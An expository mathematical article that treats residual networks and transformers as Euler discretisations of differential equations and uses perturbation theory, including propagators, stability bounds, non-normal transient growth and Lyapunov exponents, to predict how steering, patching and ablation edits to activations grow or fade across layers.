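# Residual networks as differential equations, and what this predicts about interventions on activations

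## Residual networks, depth as time, and interventions on activations

A residual network is a neural network in which each layer computes a correction and adds it to its own input, instead of passing on something entirely new. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the design for image recognition in 2015, under the name ResNet, and today's language models share it. Write $h_l$ for the list of numbers (the activations) that enters layer $l$, and $f_l$ for the function that the layer learned in training. Then

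$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l).$$

Researchers call the running vector $h$ the residual stream.

In 2017 several applied mathematicians pointed out that this formula has the same form as the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation, with the layer number in place of time. This matters to people who study language models because they routinely overwrite or shift the residual stream partway through a computation, to find out what a layer does or to change the model's behaviour. Mathematicians have long known a good deal about how a disturbance to a differential equation develops over time. If depth in a network works like time, their results should apply to these edits too, and researchers could predict whether an edit will reach the output or fade first.

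### The residual stream of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two additions to the vector $x_i$ of token $i$:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

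Attention brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it, as a weighted sum whose weights depend on how well the vectors match. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately, using two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Modern models also normalise the input to each of these blocks by rescaling a copy of the vector to a standard size, which leaves the residual stream itself unchanged. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

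The state that moves through the layers is the whole set of token vectors. With 1,000 tokens and 4,000 numbers for each, that is a point in a space of four million dimensions. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) treats the tokens as particles and attention as the force between them. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) remark that partial differential equations, in which the state varies over positions as well as time, describe such coupled dynamics better than ordinary ones. Because of this coupling, an edit to one token's vector can spread to all later tokens within a layer, but never to earlier ones.

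### The match with an Euler step

An ordinary differential equation fixes the rate at which a state changes:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = f(h,t).$$

Each starting state then follows one path, and the map that carries every starting state along its path is the flow. Most such equations have no solution that one can write down, so people compute the path in steps. Euler's method, the simplest, holds the rate constant for a short time $\Delta t$:

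$$h(t+\Delta t) \approx h(t) + \Delta t\, f(h(t),t).$$

Set $\Delta t = 1$, let $t$ count layers, and this is the residual update.

A one-dimensional example shows how step size affects Euler's method. The exact solution of $dh/dt=-h$ starting from $h=1$ is about 0.37 at $t=1$. Ten Euler steps of 0.1 give 0.35, four steps of 0.25 give 0.32, and one step of 1 gives exactly 0. That single step gives 0 from every starting point, so the starting point can't be recovered from the result, whereas the exact solution keeps different starting points distinct at every finite time.

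A trained network has no specified step size. Chang, Meng and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* that one can always write $f_l = \Delta t\,F_l$ and regard the step size as absorbed into the weights. The formal match is therefore fairly easy to obtain, since any residual network is an Euler scheme for some equation. The weights determine whether that equation is well behaved and whether the network stays close to its solutions.

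### Who made the connection, and why

In *Beyond Finite Layer Neural Networks*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2017) credit the first observation to the mathematician Weinan E. E's short note, *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems* (2017), suggested building learning machines directly from differential equations, partly because continuous systems are easier to analyse and partly because numerical analysts already had better schemes than Euler's. Kaiming He and colleagues had found that networks with hundreds or thousands of layers train most easily when the path around each layer leaves the signal unchanged. E considered this unsurprising, since each layer's derivative has to stay close to the identity to keep signals from vanishing or exploding over so many steps. E's main concerns were training error, efficiency and stability rather than numerical accuracy. The note offered differential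 equations as a source of designs and did not claim that existing networks track an equation.

Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, came to the idea through the practical problem of exploding and vanishing gradients. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to changes earlier in the network. If it explodes, a little noise in the input can change the answer, and if it vanishes, differences between inputs disappear before the output. They put an explicit step size into the ResNet formula and asked when the resulting scheme is stable. Of the founding papers, theirs is the most closely related to questions about edited activations, although the perturbations they considered were mostly noise in the data.

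Lu and colleagues wanted a principle for designing architectures. They matched networks that others had found by trial and error to known numerical schemes: PolyNet to an approximate backward Euler method, FractalNet to a Runge–Kutta method, and RevNet to an Euler scheme for two coupled equations. They then built a network based on a scheme that computes each state from the previous two instead of one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their 56-layer network had an error rate of 6.31%, against 6.37% for an ordinary 110-layer ResNet. This is decent evidence that numerical analysis suggests useful designs, but much weaker evidence about whether the ordinary ResNet was following a differential equation.

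### Neural ODEs and ordinary residual networks

*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) uses the limit itself as the model. This neural ODE replaces the list of layers with one learned function $f(h,t,\theta)$, which has a single set of parameters $\theta$. A standard numerical solver computes the output from the input, evaluating $f$ at the points needed to reach the requested accuracy. On handwritten digits, the model reached 0.42% error with 0.22 million parameters, while a small ResNet reached 0.41% with 0.60 million. The closest equivalent to depth is the number of times the solver evaluates $f$, which depends on the input and rose during training in the paper's experiments.

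An ordinary residual network can be read as a differential equation, but each layer has its own weights, the number of steps is fixed (Farid puts it between 6 and about 100 for language models), and no solver checks the error. The network defines no state between layer 11 and layer 12, so treating depth as continuous requires choosing how to interpolate between them.

Residual networks and neural ODEs also differ in what they can compute. Under mild conditions, two different solutions of the same differential equation never meet, so a neural ODE cannot bring two distinct states together, but a residual network can. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, trained a 300-layer residual network to compute $-x^2/2$ from a single number $x$. The paths of different inputs crossed as they passed through the layers, so depth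 alone evidently does not make a residual network behave like a flow.

### Three conditions behind the analogy

The first requirement for the layers of a trained network to behave like samples of one flow is that their updates are small. When studying perturbations, the derivative of each update must be small as well as its length. For example, $0.01\sin(1000h)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10, so a layer that adds it to the state barely moves the state but can multiply a tiny difference between two states by eleven. Measuring only the length of the updates is therefore not enough to show that they meet this requirement.

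The second requirement is depth smoothness, which means that neighbouring layers should apply nearly the same update function. Haber and Ruthotto give an example that violates it, in which one layer rotates the features by 90 degrees while its neighbours leave them unchanged. Deleting that layer changes the output dramatically, whereas no single layer should matter so much in a deep network that samples a smooth path. To encourage smoothness, Haber and Ruthotto proposed penalizing differences between the weights of adjacent layers during training.

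Depth smoothness is better understood as a property of the layers' functions than of their weights, because layers with different weights can compute the same function. Sander and colleagues give an example in which the weight alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ from layer to layer, and each of $N$ layers adds the square of its weight divided by $N$. The network adds 1 in total. A differential equation that interpolates linearly between the weights adds only 1/3, at any depth, because the weight passes through zero between each pair of layers. An equation that interpolates the functions instead adds 1, as the network does, because every layer performs the same update.

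The differential-equation limit requires a fixed total time, which is the condition people most often leave unstated. Textbooks such as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) take the limit with $L$ layers over a fixed interval $T$, so the step size is $\Delta t = T/L$. Doubling the number of layers then halves every update, and the deeper network traces the same path at finer resolution. If the updates keep their size as layers are added, a deeper network instead runs for longer and need not approach a limit. Chang and colleagues trained image ResNets of several depths and found that the average length of an update fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of blocks, as a fixed $T$ requires. They also used the idea in training by starting with a shallow network, then doubling the number of blocks by copying each one and halving the step size. A 50-layer ResNet grown this way from 6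 blocks to 24 took 67 minutes to train on CIFAR-10 instead of 114, and made slightly fewer errors.

These conditions do not always hold together. In the language models that Liu and colleagues measured, most middle layers make small updates that shrink as models get deeper, but consecutive updates point in only weakly related directions.

### Interventions as perturbations

An intervention changes a model's activations during a run without changing its weights. Steering shifts the model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the residual stream. The vector is often the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another. In an illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, patching a single MLP output changes the predicted word from "Italy"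 to "France". Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or replacing it with something uninformative, such as its average over many inputs.

Each of these produces a perturbation $\delta_l$, the difference between the changed and the unchanged residual stream at layer $l$:

| Intervention | What the experimenter does | Perturbation $\delta_l$ |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adds vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ | $\alpha v$ |
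| Patching the residual stream | Replaces $h_l$ with $\tilde h_l$ from another run | $\tilde h_l - h_l$ |
| Zero ablation | Deletes a component's output $c$ | $-c$ |
| Mean ablation | Replaces $c$ with its average $\bar c$ | $\bar c - c$ |

Deleting a layer is also an intervention on activations. Lu and colleagues explained the mild effect of dropping a ResNet block as only a change of step size. Chang and colleagues showed algebraically that the state at that depth differs by exactly the update the missing block would have added, so a small update means small initial damage. The algebra for one block does not determine how later blocks change that damage.

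Someone who intervenes on activations has to choose a layer, a direction and a strength, and later layers may undo the change. Ferrando and colleagues describe experiments in which later components compensate for an ablated one, an effect known as self-repair, which makes it hard to tell what the ablated component was doing. They also warn that zero and noise ablations can push a model away from the activations it naturally produces. An experiment may then reveal how the network handles unusual inputs, but little about how it normally works.

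### Following a flow and linearising a layer

Much of the reasoning about such perturbations needs no differential equation at all. Any differentiable layer has a layer Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input:

$$J_l = I + \frac{\partial f_l}{\partial h}(h_l).$$

A small perturbation becomes approximately $J_l\,\delta_l$ after one layer, and after all the remaining layers

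$$\delta_L \approx J_{L-1}J_{L-2}\cdots J_l\,\delta_l.$$

The product of matrices is the propagator from layer $l$ to the output. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in training, multiplies by the transposes of these same matrices. The formula requires only that the perturbation be small enough for the layers to respond in proportion to it. The updates can be large, neighbouring layers can have nothing in common, and updates can scale with depth in any way.

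Researchers already use this approximation to save computing time. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component tested, while attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients. Ferrando and colleagues note that attribution patching can score every connection in the network with two forward passes and one backward pass. They also report that János Kramár and colleagues found two settings in which the linear estimate misses important components, so even this weaker claim can fail at the intervention strengths people use.

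The claim that layers approximate a flow is much stronger, and it would predict more. If a 24-layer and a 48-layer model discretised the same flow, an intervention that works a third of the way through one should work a third of the way through the other. If layers changed smoothly with depth, it would be reasonable to judge a stretch of them from a typical layer, which is why Haber and Ruthotto's stability criterion assumes weights that change slowly with depth. A flow could shrink a perturbation but never erase it completely, whereas a single residual layer with $f_l(h)=-h$ erases every difference between two runs. So when a steering vector has no effect on the output, the layers' Jacobians may well explain why, even if no differential equation does.

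## What a differential equation predicts about a perturbation

When a researcher edits the residual stream at one layer, the edited and unedited runs obey the same equation from there on but start from different points. The perturbation $\delta$ therefore changes at a rate equal to the difference between their two rates:

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = f(h+\delta,\,t) - f(h,\,t).$$

This holds for a perturbation of any size, but using it requires knowing $f$ at every state that the edited run passes through. If $\delta$ is small, the right-hand side is close to a matrix times $\delta$:

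$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = A(t)\,\delta, \qquad A(t) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\big(h(t),t\big).$$

Mathematicians call this the variational equation. It is linear in $\delta$ even when $f$ is nonlinear in $h$. In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) note that solving it up to a given time requires the whole path $h(t)$ until then, because $A(t)$ is the derivative at the state the unedited run has reached. The same edit may therefore grow on one prompt and shrink on another.

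### The propagator

In a residual network the same subtraction gives

$$\delta_{l+1} = \delta_l + f_l(h_l+\delta_l) - f_l(h_l) \approx (I + Df_l)\,\delta_l,$$

where $Df_l$ is the derivative matrix of $f_l$ at $h_l$. The matrix in brackets is the layer Jacobian $J_l$. An Euler step of size $\Delta t$ on the variational equation multiplies $\delta$ by $I+\Delta t\,A$, and differentiating an Euler step of the original equation gives the same matrix. It makes no difference whether one linearises first or chooses the steps first.

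The propagator from layer $l$ to layer $m$ is $P_{m,l} = J_{m-1}\cdots J_l$. Propagators compose as $P_{n,l} = P_{n,m}P_{m,l}$, and the order of the factors matters. Rotating a vector and then stretching it along one axis gives a different result from stretching it first, so averaging the Jacobians over depth does not give the propagator.

If the researcher adds a vector $u_l$ to the stream just after each layer $l$, every addition travels through the layers that remain, and the results add up:

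$$\delta_L \approx \sum_l P_{L,l+1}\,u_l.$$

Computing a language model's full propagator is impractical, but finding a perturbation's effect on one output score takes much less computation. Starting from $p_L$, the gradient of that score with respect to the final state, backpropagation computes $p_l = J_l^\top p_{l+1}$ for each earlier layer. To first order, the product $p_l^\top \delta_l$ has the same value at every layer and equals the change in the score. Attribution patching uses the vectors $p_l$.

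In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) use the continuous version of this backward equation to study why language models often use the middle of a long prompt less than its ends. They measure each position's influence on the loss by the squared length of the backward vector there. They show how causal attention can favour early positions and how residual connections can preserve an advantage for late ones, but neither mechanism alone guarantees the pattern.

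### How fast a perturbation can grow

Grönwall's inequality gives the simplest limit. Suppose that for any two states, the values of $f$ differ by at most $K$ times the distance between the states. The smallest such $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$. The gap between two runs then grows at a rate of at most $K$ times its current length, which gives

$$\|\delta(t)\| \le e^{Kt}\,\|\delta(0)\|.$$

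The derivation uses no linearisation, so the bound also covers large edits. *Ortho-ODE* (2023) applies it to neural ODEs, using orthogonal weight matrices to limit $K$ and keep neighbouring paths close. Each residual layer can multiply a perturbation by at most $1+K$. With $K=0.1$, the bound over 24 layers is about tenfold growth. With $K=1$, it is $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million, which is too loose to be useful.

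Huan and Yuan prove that a transformer has a finite $K$ on any bounded set of states, provided that the weights are bounded and a small constant in the normalisation prevents division by zero. Their proof doesn't estimate $K$ for a trained model.

Grönwall's inequality also ignores whether $f$ pushes states together or apart. The functions $f(h)=-h$ and $f(h)=h$ both have $K=1$, although the first makes every perturbation decay and the second makes every perturbation grow. To get a sharper bound, follow the squared length of a small perturbation:

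$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\delta\|^2 = 2\,\delta^\top A\,\delta = 2\,\delta^\top S\,\delta, \qquad S = \tfrac12\big(A + A^\top\big).$$

Only the symmetric part $S$ changes the length, while the rest of $A$ rotates the perturbation. If $\mu(t)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $S$ at time $t$, then

$$\|\delta(t)\| \le \exp\!\Big(\int_0^t \mu(s)\,ds\Big)\,\|\delta(0)\|.$$

Unlike $K$, $\mu$ can be negative, in which case perturbations shrink in every direction. Numerical analysts call $\mu$ the logarithmic norm or the numerical abscissa, and ecologists call it reactivity. *Optimizing the Kreiss constant* (2019) states that, when $A$ is constant, $\mu \le 0$ if and only if no perturbation ever exceeds its initial length.

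De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, apply this bound to image classifiers built around the equation $dh/dt=\sigma(Wh+b)$, where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. They use the largest $\mu$ that any allowed slopes of $\sigma$ could produce, which limits how fast the states from any two inputs can move apart. Ordinary training usually leaves this limit too high, so they compute the smallest change to $W$ that lowers it to a chosen level. They don't push it below zero, because making every perturbation shrink can considerably reduce accuracy. This is probably because a classifier has to give different answers to some inputs that are close together, which is also a reason to expect trained networks to amplify perturbations in at least some directions.

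The symmetric-part bound does not carry over directly to residual layers. A layer with $Df_l=A$ changes the squared length as follows:

$$\|(I+A)\delta\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 + 2\,\delta^\top S\,\delta + \|A\delta\|^2.$$

The last term has no counterpart in the flow and can only add length. It is proportional to $\Delta t^2$, where $\Delta t$ is the step size, so it is negligible for small steps but may not be for unit steps. For example, the flow of an equation that only rotates the state, at one radian per unit of time, preserves every length, but each unit Euler step multiplies lengths by $\sqrt2$, and 24 layers multiply them by 4,096. For actual layers, the safe limit on growth in length per layer is the largest singular value of $J_l$, the most that the matrix can stretch any vector.

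### Growth in a system that decays

Eigenvalues are the usual guide to whether a linear system is stable, but they can mislead over short times. Saiprasad, Troude and Sornette (2026), in *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series*, illustrate this with a system of two variables. With their coupling parameter set to 10, the matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

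The first coordinate decays at rate 1 and the second at rate 2, while the second also feeds into the first with strength 10. The eigenvalues are $-1$ and $-2$, so every perturbation eventually dies out. Starting from a unit perturbation on the second axis, the exact solution is

$$\delta_1(t) = 10\,(e^{-t}-e^{-2t}), \qquad \delta_2(t) = e^{-2t}.$$

The first coordinate rises from 0 to a peak of 2.5 at $t=\ln 2\approx 0.69$, then decays. The peak is a quarter of the coupling strength, so stronger coupling raises it without changing either eigenvalue.

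The growth comes from the angle between the eigenvectors, $(1,0)$ and $(10,-1)$, which point in directions less than six degrees apart. Written in terms of them, the starting perturbation is

$$(0,1) = 10\,(1,0) - (10,-1).$$

Two eigenvectors of length about 10 nearly cancel at the start. The one with eigenvalue $-2$ decays faster, so it cancels less and less of the other. This can happen only when the matrix is non-normal, meaning that its eigenvectors are not perpendicular.

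However, a non-normal matrix does not always allow perturbations to grow. Asllani and Carletti (2017), in *Topological resilience in non-normal networked systems*, compare this matrix with one whose coupling is 1 instead of 10. The eigenvalues are the same, but $\mu$ is 3.52 with the strong coupling and $-0.79$ with the weak one, so no perturbation ever grows with the weak coupling. Growth becomes possible when the coupling exceeds about 2.83.

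For the strongly coupled matrix at $t=\ln 2$, the available estimates of growth are far apart:

| Estimate | Growth factor at $t=\ln 2$ |
|---|---|
| Decay at the rate of the slowest eigenvalue | 0.5 |
| True maximum over all starting directions | 2.56 |
| Symmetric-part bound | 11.5 |
| Grönwall bound | about 1,200 |

The symmetric-part bound is too high here because it assumes the perturbation keeps growing at the fastest possible rate, but the perturbation turns away from the fastest-growing direction almost immediately. *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) explains that $\mu$ gives the initial slope of the maximum growth and the eigenvalues give the long-run rate. Neither determines the peak in between. In a control problem in *Optimizing the Kreiss constant*, the controller that minimised $\mu$ failed to limit the temporary growth.

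The example also shows how measuring an intervention in only one direction can mislead. Saiprasad and colleagues distinguish the direction in which a perturbation enters from the direction in which the response appears. Here the perturbation enters along the second coordinate, which falls steadily from 1 to 0.25 by $t=\ln 2$. Someone who tracked only that coordinate might conclude that the intervention was fading, even though the perturbation's total length had grown to two and a half times its initial value.

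One-way influence tends to produce matrices of this kind. Asllani and Carletti simulated 11 sites in a one-way ring, with material moving from each site to the next much faster than it drained away. Disturbances in the ring decayed. When the researchers removed one link, turning the ring into a chain, material piled up at the last site before draining. Causal attention is also one-way, so the Jacobian for all tokens together is block-triangular, and its eigenvalues are those of the blocks that map each token's vector to itself. These eigenvalues don't depend on how strongly one token affects another, so they are a poor guide to how an edit spreads through a prompt.

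### What a coarse step destroys

The same perturbation behaves differently when Euler's method replaces the exact flow. In the table, size means the length of the whole perturbation:

| Method | Peak of first coordinate | Size at $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact flow | 2.5 | 0.47 |
| Euler, steps of 0.1 | 2.69 | 0.41 |
| Euler, steps of 0.5 | 5 | 0.16 |
| Euler, steps of 1 | 10 | 10.05 |

Steps of 0.1 reproduce the rise and fall fairly well. With unit steps, the perturbation jumps from $(0,1)$ to $(10,-1)$, then to $(-10,1)$, then back to $(10,-1)$, and its length stays at 10.05. According to Farid, Euler's method reproduces decay at rate $\lambda$ only if the step size times $\lambda$ is below 2. A unit step puts the eigenvalue $-2$ exactly on that threshold, so the component that should decay fastest doesn't decay.

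Along the first axis, the system reduces to the earlier one-dimensional example, so a unit step sends $(1,0)$ to zero. A residual network with these layers would erase one kind of edit in a single layer and preserve another indefinitely, although solutions of the differential equation do neither.

Temporary growth, on the other hand, does not depend on small steps or on a differential equation. *Associating the Invariant Subspaces of a Non-Normal Matrix with Transient Effects* (2019) describes the same effect when one multiplies repeatedly by a fixed matrix. If the matrix changes from layer to layer, eigenvalues are even less informative. Suppose that the layer Jacobians alternate between

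$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice would erase any perturbation. Alternating them turns $(1,0)$ into $(0,2)$ and then $(4,0)$, doubling the perturbation's length at every layer.

An exact flow keeps different states apart, but a perturbation can still grow. De Marinis and colleagues report an argument by Yan and colleagues that neural ODEs are robust because paths cannot cross, so a path that starts between two others has to stay between them. This is correct in one dimension, but in two or more, paths can go around each other. In the example above, the flow amplifies a perturbation 2.5 times without any paths crossing.

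### Growth over a finite number of layers

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent expresses the largest possible growth over $n$ layers as an average rate per layer:

$$\lambda = \frac1n \ln \sigma_{\max}(P_{l+n,\,l}),$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. An exponent of 0.1 over 24 layers means that the most stretched perturbation grows by a factor of $e^{2.4}$, or about 11. In the two-variable example, the exponent up to $t=\ln 2$ is $+1.36$ per unit of time, although it approaches $-1$ over long times. The exponent for a whole network can't exceed the average of the exponents of its single layers, and it is usually lower, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next one stretches most.

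Classical theory lets time go to infinity, which makes the analysis much simpler. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, cite a theorem that the largest Lyapunov exponent converges to a limit that does not depend on the input. An attractor, a set of states that nearby paths approach, also describes long-run behavior. Farid argues that applying these two ideas to language models requires finite-time versions of both, because the models have so few layers.

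If every layer shrinks perturbations by 5%, zero is an attractor for them in the classical sense, but 29% of the original perturbation remains after 24 layers. Each layer also applies a different function, so there is no single rule whose fixed points could attract the state. Calling an activation an attractor across depth can therefore only mean that differences shrink over the layers the model has.

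Over a finite depth, the exponent depends on the input. Storm and colleagues computed it for fully connected classifiers without residual connections. When the inputs were points in a plane, divided into two classes, the largest exponents formed ridges along the class boundary, where a small change in the input has to change the answer. The ridges faded in wider networks. In a 16-layer network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.88% accuracy, inputs with larger exponents had higher error rates. Kuehn and Wöhrer found similar ridges in neural ODEs, and made the models more robust by penalising exponents far from zero in the early part of the flow. Researchers have also measured these exponents in language models.

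Kuehn and Wöhrer point out that a finite-time exponent depends on the initial matrix of the variational equation, though this choice matters little in the infinite-time limit. The usual choice is the identity, which treats a unit change in any coordinate as equally large. This is a substantial assumption in a residual stream where some coordinates are naturally much larger than others.

### Where linearisation fails

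The variational equation leaves out everything beyond the first term of the Taylor expansion. Keeping the rest gives

$$f_l(h_l+\delta_l) = f_l(h_l) + Df_l\,\delta_l + r_l, \qquad \|r_l\| \le \tfrac12 M\,\|\delta_l\|^2,$$

where $M$ limits how quickly the derivative of $f_l$ changes. Each remainder $r_l$ acts like an extra small intervention after layer $l$, and the later layers carry it to the output. Halving the strength of an edit therefore halves the predicted effect but cuts the error to about a quarter.

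Researchers can check this without computing Jacobians by running the model once with an added vector and once with its negative. The linear part of the effect changes sign but the quadratic part does not, so averaging the two changes in the output leaves the quadratic part, apart from smaller terms.

Storm and colleagues followed a sequence of small adversarial changes that turned an image of a 9 into one that their network classified as a 4. The exponent was small at first, rose near the boundary between the two digits, and then fell again. The Jacobian at the original image showed little sensitivity, so extrapolating linearly from it would not have predicted the change of class. Linear extrapolation may well fail in the same way for a steering vector strong enough to change a model's behaviour.

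### Absolute and relative size

So far, we have measured a perturbation's size by the length of $\delta$, but whether it grows or fades can depend on whether we measure that length relative to the residual stream. In a transformer, the stream often grows with depth, and each block receives a normalised copy of it. Suppose that a perturbation grows by 2% per layer while the stream grows by 5%. After 24 layers, the perturbation is 61% longer than it was, but half as large relative to the stream.

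Normalisation makes relative size the better guide to what the next block receives. In its simplest form, it rescales a token's vector $h$ of $d$ numbers to the fixed length $\sqrt d$. To first order, a perturbation changes the rescaled vector by

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\|h\|}\Big(\delta - \hat h\,(\hat h^\top \delta)\Big), \qquad \hat h = \frac{h}{\|h\|}.$$

The term in brackets is the part of $\delta$ perpendicular to $h$. A perturbation that only lengthens $h$ has no effect on what the blocks compute, however large it is. The model also normalises the final state before it scores the next tokens, so such a perturbation can persist through every layer without changing the output.

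Because of the division by $\|h\|$, a perturbation of fixed size changes each block's input less as $\|h\|$ grows. Unless the blocks become more sensitive with depth, their contributions to the layer Jacobians shrink, and the Jacobians move closer to the identity. A growing $\|h\|$ therefore affects perturbations much as a shrinking step size does.

Normalisation also limits what very strong edits can do. Suppose the researcher adds a vector perpendicular to $h$. The normalised vector turns by about 6 degrees if the added vector is a tenth as long as $h$, by 45 degrees if it is equally long, and by about 84 degrees if it is ten times as long. Adding an even longer vector can't turn it past 90 degrees. Huan and Yuan use the same fact in their proof. The normalised inputs are bounded, so the updates are too, whatever the length of the stream.

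### Six predictions

Most of the theory's predictions about interventions require only that the layers be differentiable. If the steps are small, a network stays close to the flow of a differential equation built from its own layers. For networks of increasing depth to approach one common flow, Huan and Yuan also require the networks' layer weights, as a function of depth, to converge to a fixed curve.

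1. Moving an intervention by one layer changes little. Adding $v$ just before layer $l$ instead of just after it changes the final state by about $P_{L,l+1}\,Df_l\,v$. This is small if layer $l$ barely alters $v$ and the later layers do not amplify the difference, so the prediction needs small steps. Depth smoothness adds that the change should be similar from one layer to the next, and that the effect plotted against the layer should follow a smooth curve.

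2. Small effects scale with strength. Doubling a weak intervention should double its effect on the final state and on the output scores, and reversing it should reverse the effect. This needs only differentiable layers. It does not apply to the word that the model picks, which can switch abruptly when two scores are close.

3. Growth depends on direction. Two perturbations of equal length can end up very different in size, by as much as the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of the propagator. This again needs only differentiable layers. In general, the most stretched directions are not eigenvectors, and a perturbation can come out pointing in a different direction from the one in which it went in.

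4. Layer sensitivity limits growth. No perturbation can grow by more than the product of the largest stretch factors of the layers it passes through. Differentiable layers are enough, but for a large edit each factor has to cover all the states between the two runs, and not just the unedited one. Replacing the stretch factors with the symmetric-part bound requires small steps.

5. Interventions at several layers add through propagators. The combined effect of several weak edits should equal the sum of their separate effects, each carried forward by its own propagator. This needs only differentiable layers, and it is what would allow someone to plan edits across many layers at once. For stronger edits, the sum fails first through terms proportional to the product of two strengths.

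6. An invertible flow never erases a perturbation exactly. Applied backwards in time, Grönwall's inequality gives $\|\delta(t)\| \ge e^{-Kt}\|\delta(0)\|$. Residual layers have a similar guarantee if the Lipschitz constant $K$ of every update is below 1, because no layer can then shrink a difference to less than $1-K$ times its length. The prediction therefore needs small steps, in the sense of small derivatives, but not depth smoothness. In practice the guarantee is weak. With $K=0.5$, 24 layers could shrink a perturbation to 0.00000006 of its original length, and rounding in the computer's arithmetic could then remove it altogether.

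## Residual networks designed to be stable

Haber and Ruthotto wanted a network in which a perturbation neither explodes nor dies out, however many layers it passes through. They restricted the weights so that any network that training could produce would have this property in its continuous limit. Other researchers then built several more networks of this kind. These networks test the theory under favourable conditions. If perturbations explode or die out even here, there is little reason to expect them to stay stable in an ordinary language model.

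### Antisymmetric weights

The design starts from the eigenvalues of $A$, the derivative matrix in the variational equation. If the weights change slowly enough with depth, eigenvalues with positive real parts make perturbations grow and eigenvalues with negative real parts make them decay. Haber and Ruthotto showed both effects in ten-layer networks with two features and a step size of 0.1. When both eigenvalues of the weight matrix were 2, two inputs that started close together moved in opposite directions. When both were $-2$, all inputs collapsed towards the origin, which made them hard for a classifier to tell apart. With eigenvalues $i$ and $-i$, the network rotated the inputs and barely changed the distances between them.

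It is easy to get imaginary eigenvalues from any weights. For every square matrix $K$, the matrix $K-K^\top$ is antisymmetric, meaning that it changes sign when its rows and columns trade places, and all eigenvalues of such a matrix lie on the imaginary axis. The layer is

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \Delta t\,\varphi\!\Big(\tfrac12\big(K_l - K_l^\top - \gamma I\big)h_l + b_l\Big),$$

where $\varphi$ is a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh and $\gamma$ is a small damping constant. Training can adjust $K_l$ freely.

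If $\gamma$ is zero and $\varphi$ is linear, the flow preserves the length of every perturbation, because the symmetric part of an antisymmetric matrix is zero. A nonlinear $\varphi$ weakens this guarantee. It multiplies each row of the matrix by a different slope, which keeps the eigenvalues imaginary but can make the matrix non-normal. For example, slopes of 1 and 0.1 turn a plain rotation into

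$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A perturbation that starts on the second axis now grows to 3.2 times its length before it shrinks back.

### Why Euler steps still grow

A rotation at $\omega$ radians per unit of time has the eigenvalue $i\omega$. An Euler step multiplies the corresponding perturbation by $1+i\,\Delta t\,\omega$, whose size is

$$|1+i\,\Delta t\,\omega| = \sqrt{1+\Delta t^2\omega^2} > 1.$$

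The step follows the tangent to a circle, so it always lands slightly outside the circle. Haber and Ruthotto's condition for a stable Euler step is $|1+\Delta t\,\lambda|\le 1$ for every eigenvalue $\lambda$, and no nonzero imaginary eigenvalue satisfies it. With $\Delta t=0.1$ and $\omega=1$, the growth is 5% over ten layers and 64% over 100 layers.

Damping can offset this growth. Subtracting 0.05 from the real part of the eigenvalue (which takes $\gamma=0.1$, because of the factor ½ in the formula) reduces the growth over 100 layers to about 0.1%. However, the damping needed is roughly $\Delta t\,\omega^2/2$, so a single constant can't suit every rotation speed:

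| Rotation speed $\omega$ | Growth factor over 100 layers, no damping | With damping of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.001 |
| 3 | 74 | 47 |

Smaller steps help at every speed. With 1,000 layers and steps of 0.01, the total time is the same, but the undamped growth at $\omega=1$ falls from 64% to 5%.

### Hamiltonian and reversible networks

Haber and Ruthotto also borrowed from Hamiltonian mechanics, which describes systems that conserve energy, such as a pendulum without friction. One of their networks splits the state into two parts, $y$ and $z$, and the rate of change of each depends only on the other:

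$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \varphi(Kz+b), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = -\varphi(K^\top y+b).$$

The numerical scheme updates one part and then uses the new value to update the other. For the simple rotation with $\Delta t=0.1$, this keeps the length of a perturbation within about 5% of its starting value at any depth. Even with unit steps, the length changes by a factor of at most 1.73, whereas under Euler's method it grows at every layer.

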